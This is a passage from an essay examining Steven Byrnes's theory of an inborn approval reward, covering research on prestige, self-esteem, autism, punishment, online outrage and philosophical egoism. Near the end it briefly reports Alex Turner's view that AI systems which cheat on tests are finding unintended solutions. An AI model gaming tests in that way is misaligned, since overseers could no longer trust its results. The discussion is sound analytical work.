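The closest existing evidence is an experiment by Hughes and colleagues, in which men's reward areas responded to good ratings only from women they already liked. This seems to fit the admiration version, but an attractive woman's rating probably also raises a man's arousal, and the scans don't show which of the two mattered.

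### Why would evolution make us care?

The best-known evolutionary theory of prestige comes from Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001). Humans learn most of their skills from each other, and a learner does best by copying the most skilled person available. But skilled people have little reason to put up with a crowd of novices, so learners offer deference in exchange for access, by listening, praising and doing favours. Newcomers who can't yet judge skill can use this deference to work out whom to copy. Henrich and Gil-White call the resulting status prestige, and distinguish it from dominance, which people get through force or the threat of it.

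On this theory, Paul's good opinion is valuable because it keeps him reading Ingrid's drafts and telling her what he knows. That would have given our ancestors a reason to care about the esteem of skilled people in particular, which fits the admiration version better than the stakes version. But the theory doesn't explain what happens in Ingrid's brain, so it is compatible with Byrnes's circuit, which could be the mechanism that evolved to produce this concern.

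Byrnes may disagree with Henrich and Gil-White about why people copy those they admire. Suppose Ingrid starts reading her drafts aloud because Paul does. Byrnes first thought that her good feelings about Paul would spread to his habits, but he withdrew this in May 2025, for the same reason that he rejects empathy by default. His remaining explanation is that she copies Paul because she wants his approval. Henrich and Gil-White think people show approval to get close enough to someone to copy them. They would expect Ingrid to copy even a great translator who will never hear of her.

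In the psychologist Mark Leary's sociometer theory, self-esteem is a gauge of how far other people accept and value us. A drop in self-esteem warns us and prompts us to repair our relationships. Leary argues that people who seem to be chasing self-esteem actually want acceptance. His evolutionary explanation of why humans have this gauge is compatible with almost any reward mechanism, but researchers can directly test his claim that self-esteem rises and falls with acceptance.

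Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2015) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the desire for status, by which they meant respect, admiration and voluntary deference, is a fundamental human motive. To count as fundamental, the desire had to affect people's wellbeing and behaviour, appear across cultures and kinds of people, and not be merely a means to something else. Their conclusion is compatible with Byrnes's view that there is no dedicated drive for admiration, because Ingrid can want admiration for its own sake even if the reward behind that desire comes from a circuit that also produces compassion.

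The main alternative to a reward for approval is means-end reasoning, in which people seek admiration because they have worked out that it benefits them. Against this view, besides the argument from unlearning, Byrnes cites his impression of high-functioning sociopaths, who he thinks get by socially on learned strategy alone. They are known for making people pity them, which is a good way to get favours but a poor way to win admiration. If everyone sought admiration only for its benefits, he reasons, more people would seek pity when it benefited them more. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it rests on an impression and sociopaths differ from other people in more than one way.

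Byrnes argues that an evolved reward for being liked is useful, even though intelligent people could work out the benefits for themselves, because people aren't good enough at planning. People who can't feel pain are often very careless about injuries, although they know what injuries do. Similarly, someone who enjoys being liked will build up goodwill long before it occurs to them that they might need it.

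### Self-esteem and surprise

Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017), in *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, expressed Leary's gauge in equations. Forty people created online profiles, and a week later they lay in a scanner and saw whether each of 184 strangers supposedly liked them. A computer generated the verdicts. The strangers belonged to four colour-coded groups, which approved of the participant 85%, 70%, 30% or 15% of the time. Participants guessed each verdict before seeing a thumbs up or thumbs down. After every two or three verdicts, they rated how good they felt about themselves.

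The model that fitted best was:

self-esteem = w₀ + w₁ × (sum of past prediction errors, with recent ones counting most)

Here w₀ is the person's usual self-esteem and w₁ is how strongly surprises move it. Approval counts as 1 and disapproval as −1. Someone who knows the most generous group well expects 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.7, from its members, so approval from one of them gives an error of 0.3 and rejection gives an error of −1.7. For the harshest group, approval gives an error of 1.7. The average w₁ was 0.04, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a generous stranger's approval would raise self-esteem by 0.012 and a harsh stranger's by 0.068. Each further verdict shrinks the effect to about 65% of its previous size, so about 8% is left after six more.

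On average, the model accounted for about a third of the variation in a person's ratings. It did better than a model that included the verdicts but not expectations. Knowing that a generous stranger was coming up did not by itself raise self-esteem, although earlier research had found that the prospect of a reward improves mood. A control experiment suggested that the changes in self-esteem were specific to verdicts about the participants themselves.

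The prediction errors correlated with activity in the lower striatum and the subgenual anterior cingulate. In Lockwood's scans, subgenual activity had tracked prediction errors only when someone else was getting the reward. This overlap might fit Byrnes's view that one set of cells handles both sympathy and approval. But participants were also learning how nice the strangers were, and Will and colleagues suggest that the activity may reflect both kinds of learning.

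Self-esteem seems to respond more to recent changes in approval than to its total amount. Low, Hopper and colleagues (2022), in *Self-esteem depends on beliefs about the rate of change of social approval*, compare it to a speedometer. They reanalysed data from 121 people using a model in which participants hold beliefs of varying certainty. Suppose Ingrid has met four members of a group and one liked her. If the next one likes her too, her estimate of the group's approval rises from 25% to 40%. If she had met 40 members and 10 had liked her, one more approval would raise her estimate only to about 27%. This model outperformed a simpler one in both samples, though mostly because it did far better for about a tenth of the participants. They also tested whether people felt better about themselves when they correctly guessed if someone liked them, but adding this made the model worse.

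If these results extend to people we know, they give Ingrid another reason to prize Paul's opinion. Praise from a man who seldom gives it is a large surprise, whether or not she respects him. The results would also explain why the pleasure of praise fades. Byrnes once suggested that people get used to a level of admiration and then enjoy only what exceeds it. If this adaptation affected the reward itself and were complete, steady praise would eventually stop being rewarding to Ingrid, but losing it would still hurt, as seems to happen to some famous people.

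Will, Moutoussis and colleagues repeated the task with 61 people whose self-esteem was in the top or bottom tenth of a large sample (*Neurocomputational mechanisms underpinning aberrant social learning in young adults with low self-esteem*, 2020). The striatal signal appeared again, with no detectable difference between the two groups. But people with low self-esteem started out expecting less approval and were slower to correct that expectation. Their typical learning rate was 0.01, compared with 0.05 for people with high self-esteem. At those rates, after forty verdicts from the same group of strangers, someone with low self-esteem would on average keep about two thirds of their original misjudgement, and someone with high self-esteem about an eighth. People with low and high self-esteem learned equally well about how much strangers liked somebody else.

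People with low self-esteem had lower self-worth on average (0.62 against 0.80), and it fluctuated more even though their expectations hardly moved. A person can therefore feel better after each compliment and still not expect the next one.

Researchers have since fitted similar models to people with psychiatric disorders. *Brain mediators of biased social learning of self-perception in social anxiety disorder* (2023) uses a model in which good and bad feedback can change self-esteem at different rates, which Low and colleagues didn't find worthwhile in their samples. *Self-esteem instability in major depressive disorder* (2026) applies a prediction-error rule to the rank people expect in a competition, which is closer to status than a stranger's thumbs up.

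All this is good evidence that approval affects how people feel about themselves through prediction errors. But as with the earlier experiments on praise, we can't tell from it whether the reward is inherited or learned. The judges were also strangers with no power and no known talent, so the experiments can't show whose opinion matters.

### Autism and reputation

Byrnes thinks a strong wish for admiration often doesn't come with strong compassion, or the reverse, even if one circuit produces both. He explains this by what triggers the circuit in each person. Someone who hardly reacts to people in the background but does react to eye contact will mostly get rewards when others are thinking about her, so she will end up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare. Byrnes guesses that extraverts and thrill-seekers tend to be like this, though he hasn't checked.

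He suggests that many autistic people are the reverse. They react readily to a person at the edge of their vision, but find eye contact so intense that they avoid it. They would then get few rewards from being the centre of attention, so they would care less about admiration but feel about as much compassion as anyone else.

Some evidence suggests that autistic children do less to manage their reputations. In *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (2012), Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé asked children to rate some pictures. An experimenter then said that she had drawn one of them and let the children rate it again in front of her. Children without autism raised their ratings, but autistic children didn't.

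A later study, *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum* (2016), had less clear results. Children shared points with an anonymous stranger, sometimes while someone watched. The autistic children gave fewer points when watched, and the other children showed no response to the observer. When the game put the children's reputations more openly at risk, some autistic children protected theirs, and the two groups didn't differ.

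Chevallier and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker social motivation. *Audience effects* (2016) offers another possible explanation, that autistic people find it harder to work out what an observer thinks of them. *The Role of Eye Gaze During Natural Social Interactions* (2019) also emphasises this difficulty. Some autistic children protect their reputations when the risk is obvious, which fits this second explanation fairly well and is hard to reconcile with a general lack of interest in what people think. Averages may mislead here too, because about 30% of autistic people also have social anxiety disorder, which usually makes people more sensitive to an audience.

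Byrnes's explanation differs from both, and written praise could help test it. Written praise such as "I admire your drawing" involves no eye contact and leaves little to work out. Autistic people should enjoy it more than the same praise delivered with a meaningful look if intensity or mind-reading is the obstacle, but not if they have less interest in approval. To separate intensity from mind-reading, experimenters could compare equally explicit praise given by letter and face to face.

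### The wish to be feared

Some people would rather be feared than liked. Approval Reward can't easily explain this, because a frightened person is rarely pleased with whoever is frightening them. Byrnes therefore proposes another innate drive, to be feared or to have others submit, and thinks it leads people to seek dominance just as Approval Reward leads them to seek prestige.

He starts by noting that rodents have inborn ways of submitting, such as rolling onto their backs. Presumably some signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem produces this behaviour, along with fear and flight. A concept finder could learn to predict that signal from the animal's own fear, and then respond when another animal seems afraid. In the simplified notation used earlier, the reward would be c × a × s, where c is 1 during the social attention reflex and s is how frightened or submissive the other seems. As with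 approval, the circuit would respond most when the other individual is looking at you, and so is probably afraid of you. The evolutionary reason is that an animal whose rivals give way gets food and mates without having to fight.

Byrnes points out a flaw in this sketch. If a bully threatens Ingrid and her friend together and the friend gives in, the circuit might reward Ingrid for the friend's submission. He suggests that the circuit could switch off whenever Ingrid herself is afraid.

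The proposal also has a consequence he doesn't discuss. Fear is unpleasant, so a friend's fear should trigger a punishment from the compassion/spite circuit as well as the reward for being feared. An enemy's fear should trigger a reward from both. People should therefore enjoy frightening their enemies much more than their friends, which seems right for most of us. Tyrants who terrorise their own families would need either an unusually strong drive to be feared or a habit of seeing their relatives as enemies.

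The evidence for an innate drive to be feared is much weaker than the evidence for Approval Reward. Byrnes offers a circuit diagram and an evolutionary reason for the drive, but no experiment. Being feared also gets people what they want, often immediately, so a bully could learn to enjoy it from those results without an innate drive.

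## Can a wish for approval produce conscience and norms?

Ingrid's wish for Paul's admiration explains why she takes trouble over the pages he will read. But suppose she can't make sense of a paragraph in the original and could easily leave it out. Paul doesn't know the language, the author is dead, and no reviewer is likely to compare the two texts. Many translators would still spend the afternoon on the paragraph, and would feel ashamed if they skipped it. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward can explain this too, because people also respond to approval they only imagine.

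### An imagined audience

Ingrid gradually learns from ordinary praise and blame what conduct pleases the people she looks up to, and she comes to want to live that way. Byrnes calls this norm-following, though he admits the term doesn't quite fit, since someone who invents a fashion has no norm to follow but still hopes the right people will like it.

People are also selective about whose norms they adopt. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds but ignore or openly break the norms of forty-year-olds. Byrnes suspects that most self-declared rebels also follow norms, which they take from film characters or historical figures they admire.

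Imagining Paul's good opinion gives Ingrid a faint version of the reward immediately, without waiting for him to hear about her honest afternoon. On this view, doing so is so quick and easy that nearly everyone does it constantly, mostly without noticing. Some people might have 10,000 such moments a day, and the feeling they produce might be what we sometimes call pride.

The number is a guess, but he has an example from his own life. When someone important to him compliments a blog post, he feels a strong urge to reread it. He now thinks he is picturing that person reading each paragraph and liking it. If he is right, we would expect Ingrid to have reread her chapter that week as well as Paul's message.

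Pride seems to follow other people's values. *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?* (2020) reports experiments in 16 countries in which the pride people expected to feel about an act closely matched how highly a local audience would value them for it. *How pride works* (Sznycer and Cohen, 2021) reports a similar match for 25 admired traits. The more others would value a trait, the more people wanted to tell others about it, invest in it and demand better treatment because of it.

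This fits Byrnes's account. But people who grow up together tend to value the same things, so someone who was proud only of what she herself thought good would also match her neighbours fairly well. A harder test would use acts that she values and her neighbours don't.

### Desires that feel like one's own

Byrnes imagines a man who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends and heroes love the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, he will probably think that he really wants to walk and that reading is an addiction that keeps him from it. Among bookish friends, he would complain that restlessness keeps him from reading. The two desires could be equally strong in both cases. But he will use willpower to support the desire he regards as his own, and he would get rid of the other if a drug or a therapist could do it.

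Byrnes distinguishes feeling a pain in your knee from picturing yourself limping, which is a thought about yourself and brings some sense of how you look from outside. Thoughts about yourself therefore attract Approval Reward. In his work on how people model themselves, he also argues that a desire feels like your own when the thought of yourself acting on it seems good. Admired desires then become part of your self-image, and the rest feel like urges from somewhere else.

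Some evolutionary psychologists explain the same pattern with an evolved instinct for self-deception, which Byrnes thinks is neurologically implausible. A simpler idea, which he attributes to sociologists, is that people would like to have admirable traits and talk themselves into believing they do. He used to accept that explanation but now thinks the process is subtler.

Byrnes's version is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and its second step depends on a separate theory of the self. It doesn't easily explain why a medical student who wins everyone's praise would feel that she is living her parents' life. Byrnes allows that desires can also seem good for non-social reasons, which may explain her case, or she may secretly admire people who dropped out. Researchers could learn more by following people who move between groups that admire different people. If Byrnes is right, these people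 should change which desires they call their own, even when the desires stay equally strong.

### Wanting to deserve praise

Adam Smith would have thought this account incomplete. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he wrote that people desire "not only praise, but praiseworthiness", and he denied that the desire for praiseworthiness comes entirely from the desire for praise.

Suppose Paul singles out for praise a sentence that Ingrid copied from an older translation. He is her friend, his pleasure is real and he is thinking about her, so the compassion/spite circuit should reward her in full. Smith thought such praise should mortify us, because a man who praises us for what we didn't do "applauds not us, but another person". He thought only vain and superficial people could enjoy it much. He also described the reverse, where people take real comfort in having acted well even though nobody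 will ever know.

Smith's explanation of that comfort resembles Byrnes's. Someone who has secretly done right imagines the applause he would receive if others were better informed, and he feels that applause because he habitually connects it with such conduct. He sees himself through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". In Ingrid's case, the spectator would be a Paul who knew about the older translation.

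Imagined contempt can outweigh actual praise. Suppose Paul's praise is worth 0.5 to Ingrid, the contempt she imagines he would feel if he knew the truth is worth −0.5, and punishments count double. Her total is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the praise hurts. If she rarely imagines his contempt, and it is worth only −0.1, her total is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and she enjoys the compliment. Smith similarly described vain people as never "turning their eyes inwards".

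The same rule also fits Smith's observation that sensible people shrug off praise they haven't earned but suffer badly from false accusations. If Paul wrongly accuses Ingrid of copying, his anger lowers her reward by 1.0 after doubling, and the imagined approval of someone who knows she is innocent raises it by only 0.5. Smith's own explanation was that pain is sharper than pleasure and that a denial removes unearned praise more easily than it does suspicion.

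But the spectator is nobody in particular, whereas Byrnes's circuit responds most to friends who make the stakes feel high. Byrnes would have to explain why an imaginary spectator with no power over Ingrid raises her arousal at all. Perhaps she bases the spectator on real people who once raised it.

Smith also thought that the desire to be praiseworthy begins with our admiration for other people, whom we then want to resemble. Byrnes thinks the brain assumes by default that other people feel what we would feel, and this can explain Smith's claim, though Byrnes uses the idea for something else. He describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat the boss in a video game, and who beams with joy even though the adult keeps telling him that he doesn't care. The boy seems to feel that the adult shares his excitement. By the same default, Ingrid's imagined audience would admire whatever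 she admires in other translators. Pleasing that audience would then be nearly the same as being what she herself approves of, which is one of the ways Smith describes the desire to be praiseworthy.

So the mechanism can plausibly produce a wish to deserve praise as well as a wish to get it, but it can't show which conduct deserves praise. Ingrid might also conclude that everyone she admires is wrong about something, and act on that conclusion. Explaining this by saying that she imagines a wiser audience would make the theory very hard to refute, because it could always add another audience.

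### Who was the first to punish?

People also enforce norms on others. Byrnes first explained this as an extension of the same motive. If Ingrid's heroes value honesty, she can get them to associate her with it by being honest or by criticising a dishonest translator.

A reader pointed out a gap in this explanation. Observers can infer that you value honesty from your criticism of dishonest people only if they already know that people punish what they object to. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, punishing would win no approval, so something else had to motivate the first punishments, even if approval could keep the practice going afterwards. The reader suggested that sympathy for victims might have led people to start punishing harmful offences, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

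Byrnes replied with a two-step model. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's campaign for sushi makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy and gets angry with her. No norm is involved, and Alice isn't trying to impress anyone. After seeing many such quarrels, everyone learns that people who are angry at someone usually dislike what that person does. Carol can then use this to impress Doris, whom she admires. If Doris loves baggy jeans, Carol can sneer at Ella's tight ones, and Doris will conclude that Carol favors baggy jeans too. Carol may work herself up into real anger or just act angry.

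This explanation answers the objection logically, because the first punishments don't depend on approval. It applies as easily to norms about fashion as to norms against theft. Its weak point is the shift from friend to enemy, which Byrnes says he hasn't worked out in detail. The reader accepted the model on the condition that he works it out.

The first step has some experimental support. In *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment*, de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues (2004) had men play an anonymous game of trust. Each player started with 10 units of money. If the first player sent his 10 to the second, the experimenters quadrupled them, so the second player held 50 and could return half or nothing. A first player who got nothing back had a minute to decide whether to punish the second player, while a scanner measured blood flow in the first player's brain.

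Of the 14 men in the analysis, 12 punished a player who had chosen to keep everything, even though they had to spend one unit of their own money for every two they took from him. All 14 did so when punishing was free. When a random device had made the choice, only 3 punished, and only a little. The caudate, part of the striatum, was more active when the men wanted to punish and could reduce the other player's money than when their punishment was symbolic.

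Eleven men imposed the maximum punishment when it was free, and those with the most caudate activity later spent the most when punishing cost them money. Since they had all punished equally when it was free, the difference in activity probably reflects how much satisfaction they expected. But the caudate also helps to plan actions, and as de Quervain and colleagues acknowledge, the satisfaction could be relief from the bad feeling of seeing a cheat go unpunished. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* adds that punishing also activates the anterior insula, which is active in anger and disgust, so expected reward is unlikely to fully explain why people punish.

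These men were victims taking revenge on strangers, so they resemble Alice more than Carol. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* likewise describes most costly punishment as an impulsive, angry response to provocation. It also describes people who punish cooperative players. Anger at a broken norm can't explain this behavior, which apparently comes from concern for status and dominance.

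The best evidence for Carol's step comes from bystanders who pay to punish unfairness towards others. *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* (FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner, 2018) reports that people who punish earn more trust. Punishing therefore brings approval, but bystanders may instead punish out of sympathy with the victim. Experimenters could separate these motives by having bystanders respond to a harmless breach of a norm, sometimes in front of someone they admire and sometimes in private. If Byrnes is right, the admired observer should make a large difference to how they respond.

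Haggeo Cadenas, who writes on cultural evolution, argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reinforcement since early in human history and have passed norms from one person to the next. Learning from them is safer and faster than learning from the consequences of a mistake, because a scolding harms a child much less than a poisonous mushroom, and a farmer who hears at once that his technique is bad doesn't have to wait for the harvest to fail. But learners can trust approval only if those who give it share their interests. Cadenas relies on the philosopher Kim Sterelny's picture of early humans who hunted in groups, where everyone could see who took too much meat and everyone had a reason to object. Hungry hunters would have objected even without a norm against taking too much, which gives Byrnes's first step a realistic setting.

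Cadenas thinks babies could learn to value approval because a pleased parent brings food and warmth and an angry one brings unpleasant noise, much as Atzil's team would say. *Cultural transmission and social control of human behavior* (2010) had already treated approval and disapproval as a system for passing on culture. Cadenas reads its account as relying on a specialised adaptation to make approval rewarding, and he thinks no such adaptation is needed. Either a learned or an evolved desire for approval would be enough to spread a norm.

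### Outrage and its audience

Social media let researchers observe how approval affects one kind of norm enforcement, the expression of outrage. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained a program to recognise outrage in tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users. These users had tweeted about either a disputed Supreme Court nomination or an airline's rough treatment of a passenger.

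When the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, that user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The effect is small, and smaller in users who had been tweeting for longer, as one would expect if they had already done most of their learning. Users also expressed more outrage after a positive prediction error, when they got more approval for it than they had averaged over the previous week. Getting less approval than that average reduced outrage only among those who had followed the nomination.

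In two experiments with 240 people, Brady and colleagues controlled the feedback participants received. Participants who had just scrolled through an outraged newsfeed mostly chose an outraged tweet on their first turn, before receiving any likes. Those who had seen a neutral newsfeed started with neutral tweets, but learned to post outrage when it earned more likes. People therefore learned both from rewards and from seeing what was normal in their newsfeed. However, the experimenters gave them an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn what an audience wants, but not that they find its approval rewarding in itself.

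Tweets also reveal what people express, not what they feel. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked people how outraged they had been when they tweeted, and found that observers consistently overestimated it. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that Carol may behave angrily without feeling much anger. It also suggests how a norm of outrage could grow stronger, since people who overestimate others' anger will overestimate how much anger others expect. The link to the brain has not been established, and *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review from August 2026 that treats outrage partly as a way of signalling status, calls its neural connection to reward hypothetical.

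### When nobody will find out

Unlike Ingrid with her paragraph, none of these people was choosing in complete secrecy. Economists have tried to create such secrecy with the dictator game, in which one person divides money with a stranger who has no say. People give away about 28% on average. *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* reports that generosity dropped dramatically when Hoffman and colleagues hid each decision from the experimenter as well as the recipient. Franzen and Pointner then used random devices to disguise people's answers, so that nobody could work out who had given what, and people became even more selfish.

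Whether recipients know what the donor decided seems to matter less. Winking (2014), in *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, varied this and found no substantial difference in how much people gave. Perhaps donors cared more about the experimenter's opinion than about the opinion of a stranger they would never meet. That would fit Byrnes's view that approval matters most when it comes from important people.

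Some norms hold up better in secret. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) asked people to move a circle across a screen while their money steadily decreased. The rule was to wait at a red light, but there was no penalty for breaking it, and waiting helped nobody. Still, 70% waited. Among participants who first had to answer questions showing that they understood what waiting would cost, 58% did. On average, people gave up 48% of what they could have earned.

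Participants prone to shame waited more often, and impartial observers thought jumping the light was socially inappropriate, so imagined disapproval may well have played a part. But Gächter and colleagues conclude that some people respect rules unconditionally, whatever others do or think. A habit like that of Heyes's Victorian child could produce the same behaviour. The participants were anonymous, but they knew that a researcher had stated the rule and would receive the results, so their behaviour was observed in a way that Ingrid's is not.

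If an inherited eye detector helps to trigger Approval Reward, a picture of eyes might make people behave better. This "watching eyes" effect became famous when people in a university tea room put more money in an honesty box under pictures of eyes than under pictures of flowers. It has replicated poorly since then. In *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images* (2012), eyes made no difference to giving in a large online game, and people gave most after seeing flowers. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* (2016) and *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* (2021) also failed to find the effect. The 355 participants in the 2021 study gave no more even when they felt that someone was really observing them.

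The watching-eyes effect may be real for bad behaviour. *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food* cites a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many experiments, which found that pictures of eyes reliably reduced antisocial acts. *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* (2025) found that imagining eyes made people give more to a charity, but not to a stranger.

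These failures count against a simple version of Byrnes's theory in which the sight of eyes is enough, but they do little harm to the theory as a whole. A photocopied pair of eyes doesn't belong to anyone the participant admires, and people's arousal at a direct gaze seems to depend on believing that someone can see them. A fairer test would be to have people think about a particular person they respect just before they make a decision in secret.

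### Why guilt might last, and why it might fade

Byrnes is sure that, in the short term, Approval Reward makes people at least slightly reluctant to break norms in secret. He compares this to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop the fear. Similarly, leaving out the paragraph will remind Ingrid of times when someone caught her cutting corners, and even a faint reminder is enough to make the omission feel bad. Byrnes cares how long this reluctance lasts partly because he wonders whether pride could restrain a powerful AI.

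Suppose the thought of leaving out a paragraph has a value of −0.5 for Ingrid, and α is 0.1. If she leaves one out ten times and nothing bad follows, the value weakens to about −0.17 and keeps weakening toward zero. But if she pictures Paul's disappointment each time, and this gives her a real punishment of −0.2, the value is still about −0.30 after ten omissions and never gets weaker than −0.2. Her guilt can therefore last as long as imagining Paul's disappointment still hurts her. Real criticism from friends about other matters helps to keep it painful.

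She can also stop picturing him, or convince herself that he wouldn't really mind. Byrnes thinks people escape disapproval in the same ways that they escape sympathy, and secrecy makes this easier because the real Paul is never there to contradict her. By the tenth omission, she may have persuaded herself that every good translator leaves things out. Smith observed that people who are habitually guilty of something disgraceful hardly feel the disgrace. But guilt doesn't always fade, and he also described murderers whom nobody suspected and who confessed because they couldn't bear theirs.

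### Honesty, hemlines and cruelty

Byrnes's circuit responds when someone who matters seems pleased, whether by an honest translation, a baggy pair of jeans or a clever insult. Because it doesn't specify what people should approve of, he expects groups to end up caring deeply about nearly arbitrary things, since each member values them partly because the others do.

Such norms can persist even when they rest on false beliefs. Cadenas discusses the Kantu of Borneo, who watch birds for omens of where to plant. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has suggested that this helps them by making the choice random, since farmers who reason about where to plant tend to misjudge the risk of floods. The Kantu don't need to know this for the practice to last. Cadenas thinks approval for consulting the omens and disapproval for ignoring them can help sustain it, especially since people can always blame a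 failed prediction on a badly performed ritual.

Approval competes with other rewards. Suppose Ingrid joins a circle of critics who love savage reviews, and the thought of their delight is worth 0.4 to her. If she feels friendly towards the translator she is reviewing, the thought of his hurt might be worth −0.5. The total is then −0.1, so she will probably soften the review. But if the circle convinces her that he is a fraud and an enemy, the thought of his hurt might be worth 0.2, and the total rises to 0.6. A group that wants its members to be cruel will therefore have more success if it first persuades them that their targets are enemies.

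## If kindness is rewarded, is it selfish?

In the last example, Ingrid softens her review because her distress at the thought of hurting the translator outweighs the pleasure she would get from delighting the critics. She seems to choose whatever brings the most reward. If so, perhaps she really wants the reward, and sparing the translator is only a way to get it.

Psychological egoism is the view that people ultimately want only their own benefit. Psychological hedonism is the narrower view that the benefit they want is pleasure and freedom from pain. Joshua May's *Psychological Egoism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who supposedly interrupted his argument for egoism to save some drowning piglets. When his companion pointed out the contradiction, Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them.

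The philosopher Michael Slote gave the worry a more serious form in 1964, using the learning theories of his time. According to those theories, people start with a few selfish drives, such as hunger and thirst, and acquire all their other motives because those motives have helped satisfy the original drives. A learned motive dies out once the rewards stop. Slote inferred that even a wish to help others would be only a means to selfish ends. He claimed only that there was some reason to believe this, and he seems to have rejected egoism later.

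Byrnes's theory conflicts with one of Slote's premises, because it includes an inborn reward for other people's happiness. But it shares Slote's premise that motives die out when they are no longer rewarded. If Ingrid's compassion/spite circuit stopped working, Byrnes would expect her to soon stop caring whether Paul was well. An egoist can fairly ask whether she ever cared about Paul himself.

### Butler's stone

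The classic reply to egoism comes from the eighteenth-century clergyman Joseph Butler, who observed in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* that without an appetite for food, nobody would enjoy eating it more than "swallowing a stone". The pleasure depends on an earlier desire for the food itself. Similarly, Ingrid would hardly be delighted that Paul's knee had healed unless she already wanted him to be well.

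Butler also warned against confusing whose desire it is with what the desire is for. Every desire I act on is mine, and so is the pleasure of satisfying it, but this doesn't make me the object of the desire. If we call all such action self-love, we will need new words to distinguish someone who coolly calculates his own advantage from someone who ruins himself for friendship or revenge.

The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober (1998) replied that Butler's argument leaves hedonism standing. A hedonist can agree that the desire for food comes before the pleasure of eating, and add that another desire came before both:

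desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Sober (1992) had already pointed out that Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Tilley (2018) thinks the argument is still useful because it blocks the tempting inference from the pleasure we get to the conclusion that we intrinsically desire only pleasure. Lincoln's peace of mind is therefore weak evidence of his aim, since he may have felt it because he wanted the piglets to be safe.

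Reinforcement learning raises a different problem for Butler, because an inherited reward can come before any desire. When Ingrid first tasted something sweet as a baby, she had no desire for sweetness, but her brain produced a reward and she started to want more. The "prior suitableness" that Butler saw between a passion and its object could come from an inherited circuit. The example doesn't help the hedonist much, because Ingrid wasn't seeking pleasure either.

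Sober and Wilson reject hedonism on evolutionary grounds. A parent who ultimately wanted only pleasure would care for a child only while they believed it would bring more pleasure than the alternatives. Parents who want the child to thrive don't need that belief, so their care is more reliable. Other philosophers dispute the argument, and it would be weaker if evolution had made caring for a child so pleasant that parents rarely doubted it.

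### Shaped by reward, aimed at something else

Alex Turner deals with Slote's argument more directly by distinguishing between being trained by reward and wanting it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he describes going for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". If you weren't thinking about reward, the bite doesn't make you want it. Turner compares this to training a robot to put away rubbish in a blue room. We wouldn't expect the robot to start out thinking about how to make the walls blue, and he sees no better reason to expect it to think about reward.

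So a desire can depend on reward without being a desire for reward. May cites William James, who pointed out that a steamship burns coal throughout a voyage, but burning coal isn't the purpose of the voyage.

We can separate wanting reward from wanting another person to be well by imagining a choice in which they conflict. Suppose Paul is seriously ill and Ingrid is about to leave for a year somewhere remote. She can arrange a treatment that will cure him, but because of a mix-up she will receive false reports that he is still ill. Or she can leave him untreated and receive forged letters saying that he is well. Each false report of illness will give her a reward of −0.8, and each forged letter a reward of 0.8. If she wanted reward, she would choose the letters.

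But Ingrid has to choose now, by thinking about each arrangement. The thought "Paul is cured" seems good to her because thoughts like it have led to reward many times. The thought "Paul is ill and I have been fooled" seems bad. So she chooses the cure and a miserable year. Reward explains why the first thought attracts her, even though it is about Paul.

An egoist could say that she chooses the cure to avoid feeling guilty as she packs. That is possible, but she would probably feel guilty only because she cares what happens to him or what people would think of her. The egoist would need to show that this concern comes from a wish for comfort.

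The most important criticism of Turner's argument is that it may not apply to people. In 2023, he wrote in an added note that it addressed a class of algorithms that learn from reward without planning ahead. People do plan, and someone who understands what causes their rewards could set out to get them. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the goal for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner has since defended his claim on his website, TurnTrout, arguing that AI systems that cheat on tests are finding unintended solutions to a task rather than pursuing reward for its own sake. But this defence is about AI systems and doesn't address how people plan.

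For people, the answer depends on how the brain evaluates a plan. Ingrid should choose the forged letters if her brain forecasts the rewards she will receive, but the cure if it applies learned values to the outcome she imagines. Byrnes's account of desire fits the use of learned values, but it also implies that people will want pleasure to some extent, because a thought like "this will feel good" often comes just before a reward and so should gain value too.

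Turner accepts that people have some desire of this kind. He guesses that unless they were really hungry, most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. I suspect far fewer would choose the pleasure of a friend's recovery over the recovery itself. If that is right, hedonism describes some of our desires well and others badly.

### Does pleasure explain desire, or desire explain pleasure?

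Two philosophers have built theories of desire on the neuroscience of reward, and both leave room for altruism. Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) starts from reward. *Desire's Own Reasons* summarises the version he later developed with Nomy Arpaly, on which to desire something is for one's reward system to "constitute that content as a reward". If Ingrid's reward system treats Paul's being well as a reward, and she learns accordingly, then she wants him to be well, whether or not it gives her pleasure.

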